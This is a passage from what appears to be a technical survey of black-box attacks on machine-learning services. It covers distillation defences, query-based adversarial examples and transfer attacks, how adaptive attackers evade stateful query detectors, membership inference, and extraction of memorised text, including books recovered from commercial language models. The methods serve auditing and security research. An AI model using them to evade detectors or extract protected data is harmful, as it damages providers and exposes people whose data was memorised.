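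OpenAI concludes that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive cyber skills. The results partly support this, mainly for users with a lot of computing power. They also suggest that a student model can learn much of what the full traces would teach it from summaries and final answers. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep its models' reasoning secret, and nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment.

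### Defences and their costs to users

OpenAI has made hidden reasoning much harder to obtain, at least through the attacks it thought to test. In its automated tests, the average success rate of attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

Hiding a model's reasoning to prevent copying also has drawbacks for customers. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't inspect. During a long task, a model's reasoning is often the first sign that something is going wrong, so a customer who can't see it may stop the model too late.

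Providers also look for patterns across many queries and accounts, because a single distillation prompt can look harmless. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts about the same few skills. In October it claimed that new measures had cut the data lost to distillation by about 90% to 99%, but the true reduction may be smaller because a provider can't count distillation it doesn't notice. OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

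At that scale, even an accurate detector can flag many innocent customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 is distilling, and a detector catches 99% of those accounts but also flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 99 distillers and 999 innocent customers. It is especially likely to flag auditors, because they also send thousands of similar prompts. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which slows access for people with good reasons to want it.

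Another defence is to change the answers so that a student learns less from them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this as the teacher writes. It gives each possible next token a score of roughly

ln p(token)/τ + λ·harm(token)

where p is the teacher's probability, τ is the sampling temperature, and the harm term estimates how much training on that token would damage a small stand-in student. A higher λ gives more protection but makes the text stranger. In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, the speaker reported that students' accuracy fell from 62% to about 45% at a setting where the teacher was right 80% of the time. Most of the reasoning looked normal, but fragments of computer code appeared in solutions to school maths problems.

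Tests of defences against distillation can overstate the protection when the student model doesn't adapt to the defence. *The Distillation Game* found that students that did adapt recovered substantially more ability on two sets of maths problems. Its own defence, which combines the teacher's probabilities with those of a stand-in student, needed less computation and kept the reasoning more readable, but the paper concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

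The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends subtly altering answers only for suspected distillers. This would spare most customers, but a wrongly suspected customer would unknowingly pay for worse answers. A wrongly suspected auditor would be evaluating altered answers that other customers don't get.

A watermark may provide evidence of copying afterwards, though it can't prevent it. In a common scheme, the provider uses a secret key to mark half the vocabulary at each step and makes the marked tokens slightly more likely. A student trained on the text can learn the same preference. If 52% of 10,000 tokens from a suspected copy are marked, that is 200 more than the 5,000 expected by chance. If the tokens are independent, this excess is four standard deviations, and chance would produce one at least as large about three times in 100,000.

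In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected a student's use of watermarked text with high confidence even when only 5% of its training text carried the mark. But Pan and colleagues showed in 2025 that a developer can remove an inherited watermark and keep most of what the student learned. A surviving mark also doesn't prove that a company queried the teacher, because the company may have trained on web pages where other people had published the teacher's answers. Watermarking also slightly alters the wording of the answers ordinary users receive.

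## Finding a classifier's weak points by querying it

The bank's loan scorer refuses the applicant (1, 1) but approves (1.1, 0.9), who has slightly more income and slightly less debt. Changes this small can also change an image classifier's answer, often without a person noticing any difference between the two pictures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that is very close to an ordinary one and that the classifier gets wrong. An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong answer, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.

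Searching for an adversarial example is like searching for a counterfactual, except that the right answer must stay the same when the input changes. Slightly altering the pixels in a picture of a dog meets this requirement because the picture still shows a dog. Lowering a loan applicant's debt may not, because the applicant may really become a better risk.

### Many small changes in the right direction

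The gradient at (1, 1) is about (0.470, −0.705), the two slopes that LIME estimated for income and debt. Suppose the querier may change each input by at most ε. The best choice is to raise income by ε and lower debt by ε, which raises the weighted sum inside the sigmoid by 5ε. The sum starts at −0.5, so ε = 0.1 is just enough for approval.

Pictures have far more inputs, so each one needs to change much less. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose a simple classifier takes a weighted sum of them, with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 on each. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each by 4/255 in the direction that increases the sum raises it by 2.36. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only about 0.006. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail when someone knows which way to change each pixel.

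### Estimating the gradient from scores

A querier who sees scores can estimate the slope for input i by moving that input a small distance h in each direction:

slopeᵢ ≈ (O(x + h·eᵢ) − O(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ stands for a change of one unit in input i only. Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries per input, or 301,056 for one gradient of the 224 by 224 picture. If the step is too small, rounding error obscures the difference, as it does with curvature.

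Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*ZOO*, 2017) used this formula on image classifiers. The largest one they attacked accepted images of 299 by 299 pixels, so estimating each gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack can take hundreds of steps. They therefore updated a few pixels at a time, starting with the ones that mattered most. Even so, attacking an ImageNet classifier took hundreds of thousands of queries, according to Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (*Prior Convictions*, 2018).

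The querier can save queries by changing all the inputs at once in a random direction u. The slope along u is

s = (O(x + h·u) − O(x − h·u)) / 2h

and s·u is a rough estimate of the gradient. For the applicant (1, 1), the direction (1, 1) has a slope of −0.235, which gives the estimate (−0.235, −0.235). The direction (1, −1) has a slope of 1.175, which gives (1.175, −1.175). The average of the two estimates is (0.470, −0.705), the true gradient.

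Using random directions saves no queries when there are only two inputs, but either estimate would have been useful alone. A small enough step along s·u can't lower the score, because s·u points opposite to u when the slope s is negative. If the querier tries k random directions in a space with d inputs, the combined estimate typically captures about √(k/d) of the steepest slope. For the 224 by 224 picture, capturing about a tenth of the steepest slope takes 1,505 directions and 3,010 queries.

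An attack can often succeed with only a rough estimate of the slope. Ilyas and colleagues tested a one-step attack that was given the correct sign of the slope for a random 20% of the pixel values and used random signs for the rest. About half of the random signs were also correct, which brought the total to about 60%. The classifier still got more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures wrong. However, the attack could change each pixel value by up to 5% of its range, which is more than in most recent tests.

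Estimating the gradient from random directions is provably close to the best possible method if the querier knows nothing about the gradient beforehand, but the querier usually knows something. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so the querier can change them together in blocks. The gradient also changes little from one step of the attack to the next, so the querier can start each estimate from the last one. In 2018 tests, using both shortcuts reduced the average successful attack from 1,735 queries to 1,117, and reduced the share of attacks that failed within the limit of 10,000 queries from 22.2% to 4.6%.

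Other methods don't estimate a gradient. Square Attack changes the pixels in a randomly placed square and uses the scores to decide whether to keep the change. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports fooling ImageNet classifiers every time within 3,500 queries. *STROKE* (2026) covers about 1% or 2% of the picture and reports high success within a few thousand queries, though some of its comparisons use other methods' published results instead of testing them under the same conditions.

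### Following the boundary with labels alone

Labels hide the slope at most inputs, as they did from LIME at (1, 1). Near the decision boundary, however, some small changes alter the label and others don't. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, uses this difference to find the direction of the boundary. Suppose a querier wants the approved applicant closest to (1, 1):

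1. Start from any input with the desired label. The applicant (1, 0) will do, since the bank approves it.
2. Use bisection between this input and the original to reach the boundary, at about (1, 0.833). This point is 0.167 from the original.
3. Ask about nearby points in several directions. A little more income or less debt leads to approval, while a little less income or more debt leads to refusal. Count approval as +1 and refusal as −1, multiply each direction by its result, and take the average. These four directions give (0.5, −0.5), which is within about 11 degrees of the true direction.
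4. Step that way, into approved territory. A step of 0.167 leads to (1.118, 0.715).
5. Use bisection towards the original again, which leads to (1.054, 0.869), and repeat from step 3.

The new point is 0.141 from the original, compared with 0.139 for the closest possible point. For pictures, the method starts with 100 random directions per round and uses more in later rounds. If a step loses the desired label, the method halves it. An untargeted attack starts by mixing the picture with random noise until the classifier mislabels it. A targeted attack starts from a real picture of the desired class.

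In 2019, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared HopSkipJump with an earlier method, Boundary Attack, on 100 ImageNet pictures. The table shows their median distances, converted to the typical change in each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.2 | 6.4 | 47.3 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 25.5 |
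| 20,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 7.2 |

Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time, so 20,000 queries would have taken about 11 minutes. Making the classifier output a chosen class is much harder, partly because the search starts from an unrelated picture.

### Using another model's gradient

An adversarial example for one model often fools another model trained for the same task, an effect called transfer. The querier can therefore compute gradients on a surrogate model and send only the finished image to the target. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues made this attack practical by training the surrogate on the target's answers (*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, 2017). A querier who uses a suitable public model as the surrogate doesn't need any queries before the attack.

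One explanation is that models trained on similar data have similar gradients, so the surrogate's gradient roughly estimates the target's. The experiment with 20% of the signs shows how rough such an estimate can be.

Transfer works much less well on models that have had adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the model to classify them correctly. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. The success rates below are for two versions of ResNet-50. The query counts come from the other studies in this section and are only a rough guide.

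| Route and example | Access needed | Queries per picture | Success, ordinary training | Success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer (LGV) | A surrogate | None, apart from any used to train the surrogate | 90% | 3% |
| Scores (Square Attack) | Class scores | About 1,000 to 3,500 | Over 40% | 16% |
| Labels (SignFlip) | Labels | About 1,000 to 20,000 | 40% or less | 4% |
| Surrogate plus queries (TREMBA) | A surrogate and scores | Fewer than with scores alone | 90% | 4% |

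Transfer takes the least effort against an ordinary model, but attacks that use the model's scores work better against a defended one, and attacks that use its weights work better still. AutoAttack, a standard white-box test, succeeded on 44% of pictures against the defended ResNet-50. Against Swin-L, one of the strongest defended models, it succeeded on 26%, compared with 9% for the score-based Square Attack and about 1% for the transfer attack LGV. An auditor who tried only transfer would greatly overestimate the robustness of both models.

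*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 59 attacks and found that the best ones on ordinary models combine a surrogate with queries, whether the target returns scores or labels. One of these, BASES, uses several surrogates and adjusts their weights according to the target's answers. With ten surrogates, the attacker uses queries to set only ten weights instead of 150,528 pixel values.

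### When transfer fails

The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the method. When Djilani and colleagues replaced ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones, the success rate of BASES against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same change lowered the rate from 81% to 18%. The gradients of defended models resembled each other more than they resembled those of ordinary models, even when the architectures differed.

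The most robust surrogate may not always be the best choice against a defended target. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended models and found no link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its examples transferred. But the correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, so there could still be a moderate link for some attacks. The study also used CIFAR-10's small images, whereas Djilani and colleagues used ImageNet.

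Attacks that seek a chosen wrong answer are harder to transfer between models than attacks that accept any wrong answer. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), a basic targeted attack carried over from one ordinary network to another 11.3% of the time, and fine-tuning raised this to 50.3%. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) generated whole pictures instead of making small changes to existing ones. Its two main methods put the chosen class among an unseen model's top five guesses 21% and 30% of the time, averaged over five models. Excluding pictures that had the chosen class in the top five from the start lowered the rates to 17% and 26%.

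With tabular data, an example can fail because it describes something impossible. A method that changes each column separately might produce an applicant whose total debt is smaller than their mortgage. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied network traffic records, whose fields must also be consistent with each other. Filtering out invalid examples weakened the transferred attacks by as much as 52%.

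Easy tests can also inflate published success rates. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that allowing large changes to the input and counting any wrong answer as a success can overstate how well adversarial examples transfer to other models.

A failed transfer is weak evidence that the target is robust. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested examples from many surrogates on detectors of faked pictures. With one of the attacks, examples from a single surrogate fooled the target 7% of the time on average, but for 92% of inputs, an example from at least one surrogate succeeded. This rise is not very surprising, because if 30 surrogates each had an independent 7% chance, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. But the querier doesn't know in advance which surrogate will work, so has to send several versions to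 the target.

### Hiding the gradient

Because many attacks follow the gradient, developers have tried to make models robust by hiding it or making it useless. Suppose the bank rounds income and debt to one decimal before scoring them. Tiny changes to (1, 1) then have no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. The bank still approves (1.1, 0.9), and a querier can find that applicant by taking larger steps or following the boundary.

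Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on making the gradient unusable. To get around rounding and similar steps, they ignored those steps when computing the gradient, which for the bank would give (0.470, −0.705) again. Where a defence changed the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many such changes. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Without any added adversarial training, those six were right on at most 9% of pictures under attack. A model that relied on adversarial training, which doesn't hide the gradient, was still right on 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

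An attack with less access should never do better than the best attack with full access. If a black-box attack succeeds where a white-box one fails, the white-box attack probably failed because the gradient is hidden. Another warning sign is that attacks still fail when they may change the picture without limit, since the attacker could then replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defence can show none of the usual signs and still depend on hidden gradients.

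Secrecy can still make attacks harder. Djilani and colleagues cite work by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini in which preprocessing unknown to the attacker, such as resizing the picture, made attacks seven times less effective. Most of this protection disappeared once the attack accounted for the preprocessing.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

Estimating a gradient or following a boundary requires sending hundreds of nearly identical pictures, which few ordinary customers do. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed that services keep a history of queries and look for runs of similar pictures. Researchers call this a stateful defence, because its response depends on earlier queries as well as the current one.

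The service reduces each picture to a short description that hardly changes when a few pixels do. It then compares this description with stored ones and may reject the query if one is too similar. *Blacklight* (2020) uses a set of short codes, or hashes, as the description so it can search a large history quickly. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that defences of this kind have cut the success rate of leading attacks to as little as 0%.

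Those results came from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) examined four such defences, including Blacklight, and concluded that attackers who adapt to them can still succeed. Defences that keep a separate query history for each account fail when one person uses many accounts, which is why Blacklight keeps a single history for all users.

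Stricter matching catches more attacks but also flags more innocent customers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that consecutive stills from a security camera can look like an attack. It proposes also checking the model's scores, and flagging a run of queries only if two class probabilities are nearly equal for many of them. Such near-ties are common near a decision boundary but should be rare for pictures of an empty car park. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) also argues against judging queries by comparing them in pairs.

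The protection from stateful defences also varies with the type of data. In tests on malware classifiers, *MalProtect* (2023) found that a query attack evaded undefended models more than 70% of the time on average, and models with earlier stateful defences over 60% of the time in most cases. With MalProtect's own defence, the highest evasion rate was about 18%, though independent attackers might do better.

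No stateful defence can detect the work that a querier does on a surrogate, because the service receives only the finished picture, which may not resemble any earlier query.

### Robustness that survives publication

Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer to a given input. For the applicant (1, 1), the earlier calculation with ε proves that the bank will still refuse if income and debt each change by less than 0.1. This would remain true even if the bank published its formula.

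To certify a network, the developer needs a proven limit on how fast the gap between the top two logits can shrink as the input changes. If the gap is 3 and can shrink by at most 20 per unit of change, no change smaller than 0.15 can reverse the answer. Djilani and colleagues note that computing a network's exact robustness is intractable in general, even with a single layer. A practical certificate therefore usually guarantees less robustness than the network has. Testing with attacks can overestimate robustness, because a model that survives every known attack may fail against a new one.

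A certificate also covers only the kind of change its proof considers. If the proof limits how much each pixel can change, it doesn't rule out an attack like STROKE, which changes a small part of the picture by any amount.

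## What a model's answers reveal about its training data

A model's answer reveals something about a training record when the answer would have been noticeably different if the developer had left that record out. Certified robustness, by contrast, limits how much an answer can change when someone alters the input.

People try to learn three kinds of things about training data. Membership inference tests whether the developer used a record that the querier already has, such as one borrower's repayment history. Extraction tries to recover text or images that the querier doesn't have. Other methods try to learn what the data were like as a whole, or what is typical of one class. For example, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) mentions a classifier trained on bitcoin logs that can reveal whether the machines the logs came from had fixes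 for two well-known security flaws.

Knowing that a record was in the training data can reveal sensitive information, even though the querier learns no new text. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a patient's record was in the data also learns that patient's diagnosis.

### From a threshold to shadow models

Training lowers a model's log-loss on its training examples, so the model tends to be more confident about them than about new ones. The simplest test, from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), classifies a record as a training example if the model's loss on it is below a threshold.

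Suppose the bank now uses a large neural network, which can memorise individual borrowers, unlike the three-parameter model. It assigns a probability of 0.95 to the right answer for borrower A, a loss of −ln(0.95) = 0.051, and 0.99 to the right answer for borrower B, a loss of 0.010. With a threshold of 0.1, the test classifies both as members and treats B's lower loss as stronger evidence. But B may be a rich applicant without debts, whom any sensible model would get right even if it hadn't been trained on B's data.

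A year earlier, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, had introduced a method that learns from examples how to detect membership. The querier trains several "shadow models", surrogates for the target, on data the querier chooses. The querier collects their answers on records that were and weren't in that data, trains another classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and then applies it to the target's answers.

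Shokri and colleagues tested the method on Google's and Amazon's services without knowing what kind of model either service had trained. For models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the method's median accuracy was 94% against Google and 74% against Amazon, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers trained the shadow models only on artificial records made by querying the target, accuracy against Google was still 90%.

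Yeom and colleagues found that their threshold came surprisingly close to the accuracy of the shadow-model method. Both methods exploit overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. But overfitting doesn't fully explain the leakage, since the Google model leaked more than an Amazon model that was more overfitted.

### Comparing a record with itself

Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which addresses the problem of borrower B. It estimates how confident a model would normally be about B's record with and without training on it.

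The querier trains many shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of them include any given record. For each model, the querier converts the probability p of the right answer into a logit, φ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), because logits roughly follow a normal curve and probabilities don't. This gives one curve for the models trained on the record, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another for the rest. The querier then calculates

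Λ = N(φ(p); μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ(p); μ_out, σ²_out)

where p now comes from the target model and N is the height of the normal curve at that point. A large Λ means that the answer is more typical of models trained on the record. Here are invented figures for the two borrowers, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout:

| | Borrower A | Borrower B |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability for the right answer | 0.95 | 0.99 |
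| The same as a logit | 2.94 | 4.60 |
| Mean logit with the record in training | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Mean logit without it | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Likelihood ratio Λ | 76 | 0.92 |

The target's answer for A is 76 times as likely if the bank trained on A's record as if it did not. The answer for B is slightly less likely if the bank trained on B's record. Because B has the lower loss, the simple threshold wrongly ranks B as more likely than A to be in the training data.

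Most of the computation goes into training the shadow models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 of them for CIFAR-10, at about six minutes each, or roughly 26 hours if trained one after another. The same models can be used to test every record in the dataset. A version that needs less computation trains only models without the record and tests whether the target is unusually confident compared with them. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still calls LiRA the state of the art when the querier can train enough shadow models.

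### Why average accuracy misleads

Two attacks on the same dataset can have the same average accuracy even though only one exposes anybody. For example, one might identify 0.1% of people with certainty and guess at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about each person.

Carlini and colleagues therefore measure the share of members an attack identifies (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags very few non-members (a low false-positive rate). The table compares three attacks under the same conditions. Its last three columns give the share of members identified when the attack wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000.

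| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 | Members found, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% | Not tested |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in 10 classes, LiRA is only about four percentage points more accurate than the loss threshold, but it finds many members (pictures that were in the training data) that the threshold can't identify. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the threshold rates most likely to be members, only 48% were. The threshold was always right about the 1% with the highest loss, so it works much better for showing that a picture was not in the training data.

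Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can be too high. Suppose a hospital trained a model on data from 1,000 patients out of a population of a million, and an attack performs as well as LiRA did on CIFAR-100. The attack would correctly identify 276 of the patients, but it would also wrongly identify 999 other people as being in the training data.

In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often mistake a non-member for a member when it closely resembles one. They imagine an auditor using such an attack in court to show that a company trained on sensitive data without permission. The company could reply by showing how often the same attack flags similar records it never used. Rezaei and Liu conclude that attacks can identify a memorised group of similar records but can't reliably identify which record in the group the developer used.

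### What a bare label still reveals

Shokri and colleagues also tested the attack on a service that returns less information. The target models sorted shopping records and hospital stays into 100 classes each. The rates of wrongly flagged non-members follow from the attack's reported precision, assuming equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Data and answer format | Attack accuracy | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged |
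|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, all probabilities | 92% | 100% | 15% |
| Shopping, label only | 66% | 99% | 66% |
| Hospital stays, all probabilities | 83% | 95% | 28% |
| Hospital stays, label only | 73% | 93% | 46% |

Rounding the shopping model's probabilities to one decimal place lowered the attack's accuracy only from 92% to 89%, so it gave little protection. Hiding the probabilities altogether made the attack much less precise, but not useless.

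Shokri and colleagues attribute the remaining leak to models mislabelling members and non-members differently. The simpler rule of guessing "member" whenever the label is correct does about as well. The shopping model was right on 66% of new records. If it was right on every training record, the rule would succeed (100% + 34%)/2 = 67% of the time. For the hospital model, which was right on 55% of new records, the same rule gives 72.5%. Reducing overfitting therefore helps more than hiding scores. When the researchers penalised large weights during training, the shopping model's accuracy on new records rose to 72%, and the attack's accuracy fell to 77% even with all the probabilities visible.

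### Large language models are harder to test

A language model is typically trained on most of its text only once or a few times, among billions of other documents. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger datasets and fewer passes through them weaken the trace that each example leaves in the model.

Several early papers nevertheless reported apparently good results, with an AUC (area under the curve) of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. These papers used documents from before the model's training cutoff as members and later documents as non-members. The training data of a 2024 model can't include a news story about an event in 2026, and anyone can tell that from the story without querying the model. Das and colleagues showed that classifiers with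 no access to the model could beat the published attacks on several such test sets.

That left open whether better attacks would succeed on a fair test. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA on an unusual scale. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and assigned documents to the training sets at random, which removes the problem with dates.

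With ordinary training, which makes one pass over the data, LiRA beat chance, but its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. For the billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.553. Doubling the number of shadow models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so more computing power wouldn't have changed much. The AUC rose more, from 0.620 to 0.744, when a 44-million-parameter model was trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

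Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to a real training run. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and added one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, flipping a coin to choose which one. The institute's original model was a near-perfect comparison because it was trained on the same data in the same order, without the added documents.

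Training the model once on a new document made the document's average token about 2% more probable. For research papers from arXiv, the increase was about 4% even when the papers had not been inserted into the training data, because the model had trained on similar papers. Someone who saw only the increase could easily conclude that the model had trained on those exact papers.

With the comparison model, which no outsider would have, the basic test had an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8% of training-set members at a 1% false-positive rate. A refined version with a separate threshold for each type of document identified 31.4%. Tests without any comparison model stayed within 0.07 of chance.

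Collections are much easier to test than single documents because small effects add up. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An outsider would need 14 pairs if they retrained the model from the published recipe, or 87 if they used an earlier public version as the comparison. The test could also detect single documents that were repeated in training, and it caught most arXiv papers once the model had seen them between four and eight times.

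### Evidence and proof

An author who wants to prove in court that a company trained a model on their novel needs more than a high membership inference score. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, treat the claim as a statistical hypothesis test. The author must show that such a high score would be very unlikely if the company had not trained on the novel. The direct way to measure this is to train the same model many times without the novel and count how often the score is that high. Nobody outside the company can do this, and even the company could hardly afford it for a large model.

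Other novels are a poor substitute. Books that the company certainly didn't use are usually newer, which brings back the problem with dates. A novel full of familiar phrases may also score highly in any model.

An author who plans ahead can avoid the difficulty by choosing a sentence at random. Suppose the author writes 1,000 similar nonsense sentences, picks one by lottery, and publishes only that one with the novel. A model that wasn't trained on the novel would have only a one in 1,000 chance of rating the published sentence the most predictable. This is true of any model, because the lottery alone determines which sentence the company could have collected. The method can't help an author whose book is already in circulation.

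### An audit from text alone

Most tests for language models need log-probabilities. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) designed one for services that return only text, mainly to detect contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to evaluate it.

The auditor gives the model the start of a document and checks whether it correctly predicts the next token. The auditor then asks again with extracts from three similar documents placed in front. With unfamiliar text, the extracts tend to help, by supplying vocabulary and style. With memorised text, the model often has the right token already, and the extracts can put it off. The score is

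S = hurt / (helped + hurt)

where "hurt" counts the positions at which a right prediction became wrong, and "helped" counts the reverse. In one example, a patent from the training data had 11 hurt and 2 helped, a score of 0.85. A patent from 2025, after the model's training, had 1 hurt and 10 helped, a score of 0.09.

Only about one position in ten changes, so checking every token would waste most of the queries. The method tests up to 16 positions per document, choosing those where the preceding words also occur in the extracts. For 100 documents, that makes at most 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 queries.

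Lau and colleagues tested the audit on 11 open models whose training data are public. It distinguished datasets used in training from later ones with an average AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.732 for the best earlier method that uses only text. With the threshold set on other models, it detected 116 of 129 datasets used in training and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 others. Six of those nine errors involved the same collection of 2025 patents. The audit was less accurate on single documents, with an AUC of 0.780. At a 5% false-positive rate, it detected 17% of those used in training.

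These tests also compared older data with newer, so the researchers checked whether the audit was just detecting dates. A classifier given only the text had an AUC of 0.718, so the datasets did differ. When the researchers trained models on randomly chosen datasets, the audit's AUC was lower but still well above chance, at 0.858 for datasets and 0.706 for documents. In another test, they used two sets of problems that a text classifier could tell apart perfectly. The audit scored the sets about equally when a model had trained on both or neither. When a model had trained on only one, the audit scored that set higher. These results are good evidence that the score responds to training, though a simple count of correct predictions did even better on the randomly assigned datasets.

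The audit gave no clear findings on commercial models. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, about 93% of the replies given without extracts addressed the user instead of continuing the document, so the scores mostly measured that behaviour. Opus scored the maximum of 1.00 on a set of maths problems because three predictions changed in a single document. Two DeepSeek models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about the same on text they had probably seen in training as on text from 2026. Better models predict ordinary text so well without extracts that few predictions change when extracts are added, which leaves the audit little to measure.

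The method also requires a service that lets the querier write the start of the model's reply, and some providers have withdrawn this option for newer models. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could disrupt the audit by altering the model's outputs, and that black-box evidence alone can't prove which data a developer used.

### Recovering memorised text

Extraction can provide much stronger evidence. If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage word for word, coincidence is almost impossible, although the model may have learned the passage from a copy or quotation rather than the original source.

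In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of texts with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected 1,800 that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 of these came from the training data, and some contained people's names and contact details. Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200.

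Models memorise some books much more fully than others. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that large open models had not memorised most of the books tested, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first *Harry Potter* novel. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 96% of that novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. These figures depend on each product's safeguards and on how the researchers queried it, so they don't rank the models by how much they memorised.

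A single attempt can badly understate the risk that a model will reproduce a passage from its training data. Suppose the model gives each of the next 50 tokens in a passage a probability of 0.9. It will produce all 50 with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a querier who keeps trying should need about 194 attempts on average.

In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) therefore measure protection by the number of queries needed to extract a protected passage. A service meets their standard at level b if every black-box querier needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to get any protected passage of a given length. Level 20 means about a million queries. The attempts in the example need only about 200, which corresponds to about level 7.6.

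An estimate of the chance that a model will reproduce a passage from a given prompt has to cover any settings the querier may choose, such as the temperature. It can use the rank of each correct token among the model's options, because these settings don't change the order. A token ranked third has at least two others that are as likely or likelier, so its probability can't exceed 1/3. If 47 of a passage's 50 tokens rank first and three rank second, the chance of producing the passage in one attempt is at most (1/2)³, or 1 in 8.

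Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction, and Liu and colleagues explain why one can be easy when the other is hard. A model trained without a particular copy of a famous speech might still recite the speech because its training data included other copies, so the text is easy to extract but the membership of that copy is almost undetectable. Conversely, training on an obscure passage might raise its probability from one in a trillion to one in a million. The millionfold increase would be strong evidence of membership, but extracting the passage would take about a million attempts.

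### Why a typical face is not a training photograph

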